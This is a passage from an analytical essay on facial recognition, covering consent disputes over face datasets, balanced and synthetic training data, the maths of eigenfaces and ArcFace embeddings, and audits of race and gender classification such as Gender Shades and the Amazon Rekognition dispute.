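Michael Lyons, a professor in Kyoto, had a personal reason to read the essay closely, because Crawford and Paglen had used one of his datasets, JAFFE (Japanese Female Facial Expression), as their introductory example and shown its pictures in the exhibition. JAFFE consists of photographs that ten Japanese women took of themselves in 1996 while posing expressions such as happiness and fear.

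Lyons (2020), in *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, accuses Crawford and Paglen of a double standard because they condemn researchers who collect pictures of "unsuspecting people", yet exhibited photographs of private individuals without asking them. Lyons separates scraped datasets from those made by photographing volunteers. The people in JAFFE and FERET had agreed only to non-commercial scientific research. The organisers claimed that the exhibition qualified, but it sold tickets and a catalogue, and a companion show was part of a Prada event at Maxim's restaurant in Paris. Visitors' photographs spread across social media, and one JAFFE volunteer's face appeared for sale on Getty Images. Crawford had said that anyone who recognised themselves could ask to have their picture removed, but Lyons argues that consent must come beforehand.

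He also accuses them of getting the facts wrong. The essay says that JAFFE was made to help machines recognise emotions. Lyons says that he and his colleagues made it to test a mathematical model of how people perceive expressions, that they trained no program for that study, and that a file distributed with the pictures warns users about the labels. His second reply, *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* (Lyons, 2021), goes through the passage on JAFFE line by line and calls nearly all of it false.

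The journal *AI & Society*, which had republished the essay, largely backed him on the points it addressed. In its 2021 correction to *Excavating AI*, the journal said that the editor-in-chief had removed a figure "due to copyright and consent concerns" and that the sentence about JAFFE's purpose had also been removed. The sentence is still in the version on Crawford and Paglen's website.

I think Lyons is right about consent and about what JAFFE was for in 1996. His claim that nearly every statement is false goes too far, because some of what Crawford and Paglen describe did happen later. Lyons himself says that a colleague soon proposed training a neural network on the pictures, that he joined in, and that JAFFE then became a common benchmark for software that classifies expressions. People who used it that way often treated the labels as simple facts. The essay unfairly blames JAFFE's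 makers for assumptions that some of its users made, but those assumptions are still open to criticism.

Hypocrisy about an exhibition doesn't make the essay's claims about ImageNet or MS-Celeb-1M any less true, and Lyons doesn't say it does. He also opposes surveillance technology. He managed a team in the FERET competition in 1995 and left the field because the work made him uncomfortable. His deeper disagreement is that Crawford and Paglen worry too much about labels. He argues that even a perfect set of categories would leave the watcher with power over the watched.

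### Adding the missing faces

The natural remedy for a dataset that leaves people out is to add them. In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, nearly a million pictures from Flickr, annotated to help developers check how varied their data was. Buolamwini and Gebru had already found that IBM's gender classifier did worse on people with darker skin. IBM's researchers used ten coding schemes, which covered skin colour, the proportions of the face and its symmetry, and paid three online workers per picture to guess the person's age and gender.

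Crawford and Paglen compare IBM's face measurements to craniometry, the nineteenth-century practice of measuring skulls to rank races. The comparison goes too far, since IBM was measuring how much faces varied and ranked nobody. Their complaint about the source of the pictures is stronger. IBM tried to correct an injustice by using pictures of hundreds of thousands of people without their knowledge. It promised to remove pictures on request, but people can't ask unless they know they are in the set.

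In October 2019 the *New York Daily News* reported that contractors collecting face scans for Google had offered homeless people in Atlanta $5 gift cards to take part. Former workers told the paper that their managers had sent them to find people with darker skin and had encouraged them to play down what the scans were for. Google said that it wanted its phones to unlock reliably for people of every skin tone, and it suspended the collection. Unlike the people in IBM's set, those in Atlanta agreed to take part, but a person's consent means little if they need the $5 and are told that the scan is a sort of game.

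In 2018 the government of Zimbabwe agreed to work with CloudWalk, a company in Guangzhou, on a national facial recognition system. According to press reports, Zimbabwe would supply photographs of its citizens to help CloudWalk improve its software on darker skin. The improved system would then be used to identify those citizens. It is unclear how many photographs the company received.

Developers can make training sets more diverse and still get proper consent. The Homeland Security trials recruited hundreds of volunteers with a wide range of skin tones, and a developer with enough money could do the same for training. This would cost far more than scraping photographs, because a training set needs thousands of people. Proper consent would have answered the objection to IBM and Google but not the one to CloudWalk, which is about what the government does with software that works. Some critics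 conclude that Black people should refuse to be included at all, an argument that is part of the debate over limits and bans.

### Does a balanced set give balanced results?

All of these projects were based on the assumption that more varied training data would close the gaps between groups. Researchers have tested this by training the same network on different mixtures of faces and comparing the results.

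Balancing a training set by sex mostly does not make face recognition equally accurate for men and women. In an experiment described in *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy*, Albiero and colleagues trained networks from scratch on sets with equal numbers of men and women and equal numbers of pictures of each, then tested them on four other collections. *Automatic Face Understanding* (2021) reports that the balanced training data did not produce balanced results.

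For race, some unbalanced training sets can produce more even accuracy than balanced ones. *Mitigating Face Recognition Bias via Group Adaptive Classifier* (2020) reports training on BUPT-Balancedface with different proportions of its white, Black, East Asian and South Asian faces, including one run with no white faces. The gaps in accuracy between groups shrank as white faces were removed. But white faces also helped the network recognise everyone else, so removing them lowered accuracy for the other groups as well. *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021) tested many mixtures from the same collection and found that some skewed ones reduced bias more than the balanced one, occasionally by a wide margin.

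This is partly because these studies define bias as the spread of accuracy across groups. A program that is 97 percent accurate for one group and 91 percent for another has a wider spread than one that is 88 and 86 percent accurate, but it is more accurate for both groups. A method can therefore "reduce bias" without improving accuracy for the worst-served group.

Training data still matters. NIST found that several Chinese programs did better on East Asian faces than on eastern European ones, which is hard to explain otherwise. But the experiments cast doubt on whether equal headcounts are enough. A set with seven thousand people from each group can still have more good pictures per person, or more varied ones, for some groups than for others, and the exposure problems described earlier affect training photographs too. In 2026 *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised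 Contrastive Learning* started from the balanced set and still added a correction during training.

### Invented faces

Since then many researchers have turned to synthetic faces. They train an image generator on photographs of real people and use it to produce pictures of people who don't exist, choosing how many pictures to make of each and the mix of sex, age and ethnicity. *A Comparative Study on Synthetic Facial Data Generation Techniques for Face Recognition* (2025) identifies the two main advantages as avoiding pictures scraped without consent and filling gaps in existing sets.

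So far synthetic faces have delivered only part of this. The generator has to learn from real faces, and *Beyond Real Faces* (2025), which compares many of the available sets, notes that researchers scraped much of that real data without consent. The people in those photographs are no longer in the set that developers share, which is a real gain for their privacy, but their faces were still used without permission to train the generator.

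*Beyond Real Faces* reports that networks favoured white faces whether they were trained on real or synthetic pictures. On a test with four ethnic groups, networks trained on most of the synthetic sets did worse for every group than networks trained on real pictures, though one synthetic set, VariFace, beat a widely used real one. Networks trained on real pictures typically had the most trouble with Asian faces, and those trained on synthetic pictures with African ones. *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* (2026) used synthetic data to help networks with small, blurry images like those from security cameras. Accuracy improved, but the differences between groups did not consistently shrink.

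*SynthFaces*, from October 2026, is a large set designed to be balanced from the start. The network trained on it was the fairest in the researchers' comparison, by their own measure, but it was right only 76 percent of the time on average across the five standard tests. On one of them, Labeled Faces in the Wild, it scored 91 percent, where Facebook's network had reached 97 percent in 2014. The researchers attribute the low accuracy to an early stage of training. Until accuracy improves, the fairness result is hard to interpret, because their measure is a ratio of error rates. A program with error rates of 30 percent for one group and 20 percent for another has a ratio of 1.5. A much more accurate program, with rates of 0.2 and 0.1 percent, has a ratio of 2 and so looks less fair.

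Synthetic faces may turn out to be more useful for measuring bias than for removing it. The mugshot and border comparisons could not change a person's skin tone while keeping lighting, pose and expression the same. A generator can come close, and *GANDiff FR* (2025) sets out a way to vary these one at a time to see which causes the errors. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (Geradts, 2026) uses synthetic faces to study bias in the comparisons that forensic examiners present as evidence. Geradts first checked the faces against real ones, because a generator sometimes memorises its training pictures and reproduces a real person's face.

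## Alignment and encoding: how a face becomes a list of numbers

Training photographs affect the finished program through the encoding step. Alignment, the step before encoding, is much older than the computer.

### Galton's average face

In 1878 Francis Galton showed the Anthropological Institute how to blend several portraits into one. Sir Edmund Du Cane, the head of the prison service, had given him a large collection of convict photographs, and Galton was looking for criminal types among them.

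As Galton explains in *Composite Portraits*, he laid a small frame with two crossed threads over each photograph and turned it until one thread ran through both pupils and the other passed midway between them. Then he pricked two holes in each photograph. When he hung the pictures on a pair of pins through these holes, all the eyes lined up. He photographed them one after another on a single plate. If a normal copy needed an exposure of 80 seconds, each of eight portraits got 10. Galton called the result "the portrait of a type and not of an individual". Features that many faces shared came out dark and sharp, and individual peculiarities left almost no trace.

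In his first trials, Galton blended the faces of people convicted of murder, manslaughter and violent robbery. The composites were much better looking than the original faces, and the villainous irregularities, as he called them, had disappeared. He wrote that the portraits showed "the man who is liable to fall into crime", though the result could also be a sign that there was no criminal face to find. Burbridge's *Francis Galton Family Composite* lists Jewish schoolboys and members of the Royal Engineers among the other groups he blended.

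### Eigenfaces: storing the difference from the average

The eigenface method also starts with an average face. Turk and Pentland (1991) built it into a working system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described in *Eigenfaces for Recognition*. They treated a photograph of 128 by 128 pixels as a list of 16,384 brightness values. They averaged the lists for a set of training faces, pixel by pixel, and subtracted the average from each face, leaving only that face's differences from the average.

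This is still 16,384 numbers. A statistical technique called principal component analysis shortens the list by finding the patterns in which the training faces deviate most from the average. Each pattern is itself a picture the size of a face, and looks like a ghostly one, so Turk and Pentland called it an eigenface. The program then describes any new face by how strongly each pattern is present in it:

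wₖ = uₖ · (Γ − Ψ)

Here Γ is the new photograph, Ψ is the average face and uₖ is the kth eigenface. The dot means that the program multiplies the two lists pixel by pixel and adds up the products to get a single number, the weight wₖ. With seven eigenfaces, seven weights replace 16,384 pixels. The program recognises a person if the new photograph's weights are close enough to those it has on file.

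Suppose that a photograph has only three pixels, one each for the eyes, the cheeks and the mouth.

| Face | Eyes | Cheeks | Mouth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training face 1 | 100 | 150 | 100 |
| Training face 2 | 60 | 150 | 100 |
| Training face 3 | 80 | 160 | 100 |
| Training face 4 | 80 | 140 | 100 |
| Average | 80 | 150 | 100 |
| Anna | 90 | 155 | 100 |
| Beth | 90 | 155 | 130 |

The training faces differ at the eyes and the cheeks but never at the mouth, so the method produces one eigenface for the eyes, one for the cheeks, and none for the mouth. Anna is 10 brighter than average at the eyes and 5 brighter at the cheeks, so her weights are 10 and 5. Beth's mouth is much brighter than Anna's, but her weights are also 10 and 5, so the program can't tell the two women apart.

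Turk and Pentland included a check that would catch this. Their program measures how much of a picture its eigenfaces fail to describe, and if that amount is above a set limit, it classifies the picture as not showing a face. If the limit is loose, the program mistakes Beth for Anna, and if it is strict, the program doesn't count Beth as a face.

Real eigenfaces mix all the pixels together, so the gaps are harder to spot. Turk and Pentland trained on 16 people. They took the idea from Sirovich and Kirby, who found that about 40 eigenfaces could reproduce 115 pictures of white men with an error of about 2 percent. That figure doesn't measure how well the same 40 would reproduce anyone else.

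The system also needed the faces to be well aligned. On about 2,500 pictures of the 16 people, it named the right person 96 percent of the time when the lighting changed, 85 percent when the head was at a different angle and only 64 percent when the head appeared at a different size.

Eigenfaces and Galton's composites both line up a collection of faces that somebody chose and average them. Galton kept the average and lost the individuals, while Turk and Pentland subtracted it and kept what was individual, because what all the faces have in common doesn't help a program tell people apart. Galton also had to sort people into a group first, and he hoped the picture would show him something about the group. Turk and Pentland needed no groups, and near the start of their paper they call the ability to infer character from a face "suspect".

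Da Hora argues that only the medium and the scale have changed from Galton's composites to today's embeddings. But Galton's composites averaged away the individual differences that eigenfaces keep. The mathematics is a closer link, since Karl Pearson, who published the technique behind eigenfaces in 1901, later held the professorship of eugenics that Galton had endowed. This shows who wanted such tools and why, but the same technique also compresses weather records, so we can't infer from its history what a face program does with it.

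### From five points to 512 numbers

Neural networks have replaced eigenfaces, and the method has been stable for years. *DenseFace* (Bultygov, Seliutin and colleagues, 2026) prepares its photographs in much the same way as *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018), the best-known version.

First a program finds five landmarks on the face: the two eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. The software then brings these points as close as it can to their fixed positions in the square of 112 by 112 pixels. Because it moves the face as a whole, it can't match all five points exactly on every face. If someone's eyes are unusually far from their mouth relative to the rest of their face, they still are afterwards, and the network can use that distance. Some systems also redraw a turned face as if it were looking straight ahead, as Facebook's 2014 system did.

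An embedding of 512 numbers typically takes about 2,000 bytes, while FaceIt, an older commercial product that Introna and Wood examined, could store a face in 84. An engineer can print out an eigenface and look at it, but nobody can say what the 300th number in an embedding measures. The network also doesn't store an average face.

To compare two embeddings, a and b, the software usually calculates their cosine similarity:

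similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the lists, so only their directions matter. With two numbers instead of 512, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. Each embedding is like a point on the surface of a globe. Two points in the same place score 1, and two points a quarter of the way round from each other score 0. A globe with 512 dimensions has a great deal of room, and most pairs of strangers score near 0.

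Training decides where the points go. In ArcFace, each person in the training set has a point on the globe called a centre, and the network should place every photograph near the centre of the right person. The loss is a number that measures how far it falls short, and training consists of adjusting the network to reduce it. For one photograph the loss is

L = −log [ e^(s·cos(θ + m)) / ( e^(s·cos(θ + m)) + Σ e^(s·cos θⱼ) ) ]

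θ is the angle between the photograph and the centre of the right person, and θⱼ is the angle between the photograph and the centre of another person j. The sum Σ covers everyone else in the training set. If the right centre is much closer than any of the others, the fraction is almost 1 and the loss is almost 0. The multiplier s, which Deng and colleagues set to 64, makes the fraction change sharply with small differences in angle.

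The new part is the margin, m, which adds 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees, to the angle between the photograph and its own centre. Suppose a photograph lies 40 degrees from the right centre and 60 degrees from the nearest wrong one. Without the margin, the loss is practically zero and the network has nothing left to improve. With the margin, the formula treats the 40 degrees as 69, so the wrong centre appears closer and the loss jumps to about 8.7. The margin therefore makes the network keep pulling photographs of the same person together long after it can tell the people in its training set apart.

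Deng and colleagues throw the centres away when training ends and keep the network, which can encode anyone, including people who weren't in the training set.

### Why some faces crowd together

Deng and colleagues trained on a cleaned-up version of MS-Celeb-1M, the collection that Microsoft later withdrew. They employed annotators for particular ethnic groups to sort out the difficult cases, because people find it very hard to tell similar, unfamiliar faces apart. Galton noticed something similar in 1878, when he wrote that a traveller who has just arrived among people of another race thinks they look very much alike, and that a Hindu had as much trouble telling Englishmen apart.

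The loss formula suggests why a network could end up in the traveller's position. Suppose a training set has 10,000 people, of whom 100 belong to a minority. For a photograph of someone in the minority, 9,900 of the 9,999 wrong centres belong to the majority. The network can separate the photograph from all of these by detecting features that the minority shares. Only the other 99 require it to learn what distinguishes one member of the minority from another. The imbalance is greater in pairs of people. The set contains about 49 million pairs within the majority and 4,950 within the minority, so the minority is 1 percent of the people but accounts for only about 0.01 percent of the pairs.

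Such a network is likely to place new members of the minority close together on the globe, as the eigenfaces did with Anna and Beth. Their similarity scores are then high, which leads to false positives.

Bultygov and colleagues measured this crowding among 54,000 people, with equal numbers from each of four racial groups and each sex, by looking at how tightly the 128 nearest faces were packed around any given face. Faces of women and of people who weren't white tended to have closer neighbours. Photographs of the same person clustered about equally tightly in every racial group, so the crowding is between different people. With one threshold for everyone, the African, Asian and Indian faces in one standard test had roughly five to nine times as many false positives as the white faces.

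They then lowered the similarity scores of faces in crowded regions, without retraining the network. For their strongest network, this cut the false positive rates of the other three groups to between 1.2 and 1.7 times the white rate, and the network recognised just as many people correctly. The size of the correction depends on the number of neighbours used. With 10 neighbours instead of 128, two other networks overcorrected, leaving the other groups with at most 3 percent of the white rate. With 1,024 neighbours, those groups' rates stayed at about three to five times the white rate. Someone still has to decide how far to correct, and needs a balanced test to do it.

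Too few faces in training can't be the only cause of crowding. As the previous section described, balanced training sets often fail to close the gaps, and Bultygov and colleagues found that, by the usual measure, networks trained on large, skewed sets did as well as those trained on balanced ones. Skin tone plays a limited part. According to *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias* (2022), two people with similar skin tones are more likely to match falsely, but dark skin in itself does not seem to cause false matches.

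### Were minority faces easier to recognise?

In 2004, Introna and Wood tried to work out from the mathematics which faces the software would treat differently. They reasoned that if a program stores each face as its deviation from a standard face, minorities, who deviate most from the standard, "might become easier to recognise". They expected a similar result from programs that measure distances between facial features, because these would work best on faces unlike the rest of the database.

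The 2002 government test couldn't settle whether race affected recognition, because most of the photographs in its large collection were of Mexican visa applicants. Introna and Wood relied instead on a 2003 study by Givens and colleagues, which tested eigenface-type programs and found Asian and African-American people easier to identify than white people. Introna and Wood predicted that the groups that were easier to recognise would also face more false alarms.

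Later tests confirm only part of the first prediction. *The Impact of Racial Distribution* cites work by Krishnapriya and colleagues which found that, at one fixed threshold, white people had more missed matches and African-Americans had more false matches, as Introna and Wood would have expected. But in the NIST tests described earlier, some minorities had more missed matches than white people. So whether a minority is easier to recognise depends on which minority it is and on the photographs.

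The second prediction has held up better, although it doesn't follow from the first. A face that stands out from everyone else's should set off fewer false alarms, because nobody else's face will score as a close match. Introna and Wood left out the possibility that people deviate from the standard in the same direction. If faces were places on a map, the average face would be at the centre of a town, most people would live scattered around the town, and the minority would live in one village 20 kilometres away. A program will easily find the only villager in a database of townspeople, but if the database contains the whole village, it will start mixing up the neighbours.

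False negatives come from comparing pictures of the same person, and false positives come from comparing pictures of different people. If a network gives one group higher scores in both kinds of comparison, that group gets fewer false negatives and more false positives.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the network gives all members of a group one shared feature that accounts for a tenth of the squared length of each embedding. A score between two members is then 0.1 plus nine-tenths of what it would have been without that feature. Suppose also that scores without the feature follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10, and that the threshold is 0.35.

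| | Average score, different people | Average score, same person | False positives per 100,000 | False negatives per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the shared feature | 0 | 0.60 | 23 | 620 |
| With the shared feature | 0.10 | 0.64 | 270 | 64 |

The second group has almost twelve times as many false positives and about a tenth as many false negatives. Real differences are messier, but NIST gives the same basic explanation, that false positives vary when a program's scores are shifted for one group.

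*Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (2020) points out that shared race and gender alone seldom raise false matches to unacceptable levels when a program compares two pictures, but they can in large searches. In the invented example, searching 10,000 people from the second group would produce about 27 false matches, compared with about 2 for the first.

In this example, if the operator raised the threshold for the second group to 0.415, both of its error rates would exactly match the first group's, so the network hasn't lost any information about the second group. The real pattern for women is worse. In ArcFace scores reproduced in *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy*, photographs of two different women scored higher than photographs of two different men among white, African-American and Asian people alike. But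 two photographs of the same woman scored lower than two photographs of the same man. Women therefore had more errors of both kinds, and changing the threshold for them would reduce one kind only by increasing the other.

### The person and the proxy

Bultygov and colleagues want the embedding to work equally well for everyone. Da Hora, a computer scientist, thinks such an embedding would still wrong the people it describes, and she goes through the pipeline to show where.

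Detection crops the image to the face, removing the body, the gestures and the people nearby. Alignment treats a tilted head or a passing expression as a defect to remove. Encoding keeps only what helps to compare one face with another. An institution that wanted to know whether two images show the same person learns instead whether two points are close enough. People can argue about identity using context, such as where someone was that night, but once a threshold is set, there is only one answer to whether the points are close enough. Da Hora compares the procedure to Victor Frankenstein's, who took bodies apart, stitched the pieces into something new and then refused to be accountable to it.

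Da Hora calls the result "computational epistemicide". She adapts the term from the Brazilian philosopher Sueli Carneiro, who used "epistemicide" for the way a society denies Black people any authority as knowers. Da Hora argues that the institution gives the number more authority than people, not that people stop recognising each other. She cites Robert Williams, who told a Detroit police officer that he wasn't the man in a surveillance picture. The officer replied, "The computer says it's you."

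She writes that the compression from aligned face to embedding is about 4,000 to 1, but that is the ratio for the whole scene, where 2 million pixel values divided by 512 is about 3,900. The aligned face has 12,544 pixels, so the step from face to embedding is only about 25 to 1. The pipeline discards most of the data when the software crops the picture, and much of that data is wall and pavement. This weakens the image of a face crushed into a tiny list, but it fits another part of her argument, because cropping also removes the context.

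Da Hora argues that facial recognition differs from other measurements that discard information because people have to submit to it on unequal terms. A thermometer reduces a sick person to one number, and she agrees that this does no violence. But someone who needs to claim welfare, cross a border or avoid suspicion can't choose how a facial recognition system will represent them. The standard it uses also comes from training data that reflect a long history of who counted as a normal person and who counted as a deviation.

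This is a good answer, but if compulsion and unequal stakes make the difference, then the harm doesn't lie in the embedding alone, although da Hora says elsewhere that the method of representation itself causes it. A phone turns its owner's face into numbers in much the same way, but the owner can use a PIN instead. Da Hora would probably reply that nobody can separate the method from its history, which is why she wants to abolish the technology rather than repair it. The history does show up in the measurements, but Bultygov and colleagues could undo much of the crowding by adjusting the scores, so at least that part isn't built into the idea of an embedding.

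The alternatives she proposes include credentials that people hold themselves and disclose when they choose to. Credentials are proxies for a person too, so the problem with an embedding is who controls it, rather than that it is a proxy. People can usually decide when to show a credential, and its issuer can replace it if it is stolen. A camera can capture a face without the person noticing, and the person can't get a new one.

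## Race and gender labels: how people are sorted into categories

Recognition software can compare two embeddings without labels such as "woman" or "Asian". Companies use these labels in the facial analysis software they sell, which sorts faces into categories, and researchers use them to test whether recognition software makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. In both cases somebody first has to label a set of photographs, and how they do it limits what anyone can learn afterwards.

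### Where a label comes from

Annotators often guess a person's label from a photograph, as IBM's online workers did for Diversity in Faces. The label reflects how the person looks to a stranger, and people in Brazil and Japan don't sort others into the same categories.

A government file may record a person's country of birth, which Grother and colleagues used for their border photographs. An official can check a birthplace, but it is a rough guide to ancestry. A white woman born in Nairobi, for example, counts as east African. US mugshots come with a race code from the police record, and the officer who entered it may have asked the person or judged by appearance.

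Researchers who recruit volunteers can ask them their race and gender, as the Department of Homeland Security's researchers did. This is the only method that gives people a say in how they are labeled, though the form still limits their answers. It doesn't work for a million photographs scraped from the web.

Racial Faces in the Wild, a test set from the team that made BUPT-Balancedface, sorts people into the same four racial groups. The team picked out Asian and Indian people by the nationality listed in an online database, treating nationality as race, and used a commercial program, Face++, to estimate from appearance who was white and who was African.

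In a 2020 study of how image databases define race and gender, Morgan Klaus Scheuerman and colleagues at the University of Colorado found that the databases' creators rarely gave a source for their definitions or described how the definitions were applied.

### Two outputs and no third

A gender classifier gives each face a raw score for "female", *a*, and another for "male", *b*. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

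P(female) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

The probabilities of "female" and "male" always add up to 1. The formula turns scores of 2 for female and 1 for male into probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. A photograph unlike anything in the training set might score −5 and −6, but it would get the same probabilities because only the difference between the scores matters. The program can't return "neither" or "can't tell" unless the developer builds in that option.

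*How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) examined ten commercial services that analyse or label images. Eight classified gender, all with two categories. Seven used male and female (or M and F), while Clarifai used "masculine" and "feminine" and called the category "gender appearance". The probabilities reported for the chosen gender never fell below 0.5. Clarifai gave a young woman standing next to a statue a probability of 0.500002 for female and 0.49997 for male. Three of the services, including Microsoft's, reported no probability, so a developer using them could not distinguish a near tie from a certainty.

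### *Gender Shades*

Before 2018, researchers learned little about race from tests of gender classifiers. NIST compared people from ten places, none of them in Africa or the Caribbean. Another team divided everyone into Caucasian and non-Caucasian and concluded that ethnicity made no difference.

Buolamwini and Gebru built a test set to reveal any difference between groups. They collected the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament, 661 from Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa and 609 from Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries whose parliaments had a high share of women. Members of parliament are public figures, and government websites publish their photographs under licences that allow reuse. The portraits were also easy to classify, because the sitters were cooperative and faced the camera.

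Buolamwini and Gebru labelled skin type instead of race, partly because racial categories change from country to country and partly because people who identify as Black in the United States have skin of many shades. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which the dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised in the 1970s to judge how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. It runs from type I, which burns easily, to type VI, the darkest. Three annotators, including the two researchers, rated each portrait, and a dermatologist made the final decision. To allow for ratings that were off by one type, they merged types I to III into "lighter" and IV to VI into "darker". They assigned gender from names, titles such as Mr or Ms, and appearance.

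In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, the same Chinese product that helped label Racial Faces in the Wild. The table shows the percentage of each group that the classifiers misclassified.

| Classifier | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
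| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

(Buolamwini and Gebru define the error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which would measure how often the label "female" is wrong. Their figures fit together only if it is the share of each group that got the wrong label.)

The set of parliamentarians contains about 271 darker-skinned women and 385 lighter-skinned men. IBM's classifier labelled about 94 of the women as men, and one of the men as a woman. Darker-skinned women were 21 percent of the set but between 61 and 72 percent of the errors. Buolamwini (2019), in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the error rate reached 47 percent for women with the darkest skin, close to the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

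Splitting the results by sex alone or by skin tone alone would have hidden most of this. Face++ made mistakes on 16.5 percent of darker faces but on almost none of the darker-skinned men, so the combined figure would have wrongly suggested a problem with dark skin in general.

The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where lighting and pose were consistent and the members' skin ranged from very light to very dark. Microsoft's classifier misclassified 23.8 percent of the darker-skinned women and no one else. The lighter-skinned comparison group was small (about 27 women and 64 men), but the gap is far too large to be due to sampling chance.

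The cause of the errors is harder to establish. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that dark skin might go together with face shapes, or ways of presenting as a woman, that were rare in the training photographs. Later work by Muthukumar and colleagues, which Scheuerman and colleagues describe, supports this suggestion. It found that neither skin type nor hair length predicted how accurate the classifiers were, and that the eyes, cheeks and lips mattered most. The classifiers may have learned to rely on eye make-up and lipstick.

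### The second audit, and Amazon's reply

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to Microsoft, IBM and Face++ in December 2017 and named the companies publicly in February 2018. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini ran the same portraits through the companies' updated software in August 2018. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The gap in error rates between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++. IBM's gap was still 16.7 points.

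Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not covered. Amazon's Rekognition service misclassified the gender of 31.4 percent of darker-skinned women and Kairos misclassified 22.5 percent, while neither made a mistake on a lighter-skinned man. This suggests that public embarrassment had led the companies in the first audit to improve. Nobody had given those companies the test portraits, but the first paper explained how to collect them, so some of the improvement may be specific to the parliamentarians in the test.

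IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 percent on darker-skinned women for its new version, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17.0 percent. IBM had counted only the answers its program gave with more than 99 percent confidence. Raji and Buolamwini took whichever label scored higher, as a developer who just wanted an answer would.

Police forces in Florida and Washington were using Rekognition, so the result made news, and Amazon objected. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud business, argued that classifying gender and recognising people are separate features with different technology and training data, so errors in one don't measure errors in the other. He also said the researchers had tested an outdated version and had not stated their confidence threshold. In its own test, on 1,000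 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, Amazon had found no significant difference in how well Rekognition classified gender. The technology think tank ITIF agreed with him in its *Note to Press* (2019).

About two dozen researchers answered in April 2019 with an open letter asking Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to the police. Gebru signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio, who had recently won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. They replied that the two tasks are closely related and that "bias found in one system is cause for concern in the other", as quoted in VentureBeat's *Prominent AI researchers call on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition facial analysis*.

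Wood was right to separate gender classification from face recognition, but his complaint about the threshold is weaker. Amazon recommended the 99 percent threshold for police searches, which are a recognition task, and Wood gave no recommended figure for gender. His test grouped people by ethnicity, not skin type, so it could have missed a problem confined to the darkest faces.

He was wrong, at least as a general matter, that the underlying technology is completely different. In *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories*, Neto, Damer and colleagues (2025) froze a trained recognition network and added a single layer with four outputs, one for each of four ethnic groups. The result classified ethnicity far better than a network they trained from scratch for that task. The recognition network had not been trained to classify ethnicity, but its embeddings already contained the information. Amazon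 may still have built its products separately.

The letter's signatories had given a good reason to test recognition, and NIST published such a test that December, though Amazon had not submitted its software. Among Americans, false positives were often most common for Black women.

### People the two categories leave out

*Gender Shades* used the same two gender categories as the products it tested, and Buolamwini and Gebru wrote that this doesn't adequately represent gender or transgender people. In *The Misgendering Machines* (2018), Keyes examined how research on automatic gender recognition treats gender. The review covered 58 papers from about 30 years, according to Vice. More than 90 percent of the time, the researchers assumed there were two genders, and more than 70 percent of the time they assumed that a person's gender never changes. Of the papers specifically about gender, more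 than 80 percent treated it as purely physical.

Scheuerman and colleagues tested gender classifiers on photographs posted under hashtags that people use to describe their own gender. They asked seven queer, trans or non-binary acquaintances for such words and picked seven that were also common Instagram hashtags. For each hashtag they collected 350 public photographs that showed one clear, unfiltered face, 2,450 in all. They left out Face++ because its terms allowed the company to keep the pictures for its own research. Quaresmini and Zanotti (2025), in *Fairness Through Feedback*, reproduce the share of correct labels for the four hashtags that the classifiers were able to label correctly.

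| Classifier | #woman | #man | #transwoman | #transman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99.4% | 95.4% | 90.6% | 61.7% |
| Clarifai | 95.1% | 98.3% | 77.4% | 76.0% |
| IBM | 98.6% | 97.4% | 94.3% | 71.4% |
| Microsoft | 100.0% | 99.4% | 87.1% | 72.8% |
| Average | 98.3% | 97.6% | 87.3% | 70.5% |

Amazon's classifier labelled 134 of the 350 trans men female. The other three hashtags were #nonbinary, #genderqueer and #agender, and every possible output was wrong for those 1,050 photographs. People who tag their gender in public may not be representative of trans people in general, and a hashtag can be a joke or a topic, so the exact percentages should be treated with caution. Better sampling would not have improved the non-binary results, though, because the only available labels were male and female.

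Some of these services also label whole images with everyday words, and these labels did not follow the two-way gender split. A single photograph could get the labels "boy", "daughter" and "son". For one picture, Amazon's image labels included "female" with a score of 0.61, while its gender classifier gave its result 99 percent confidence.

A wrong label can be trivial when software is choosing an advertisement. At an airport, a mismatch between the program's label and a traveller's documents could make it hard to get through security, Scheuerman warns in University of Colorado Boulder's *Facial recognition software has gender problem* (2019). The Australian app Giggle, a social network for women, used a gender classifier to screen new members. It accepted Roxanne Tickle, a trans woman, but a person who later reviewed her picture removed her, and she sued. Although the classifier had accepted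 her, using it made membership depend on how a person's face was judged.

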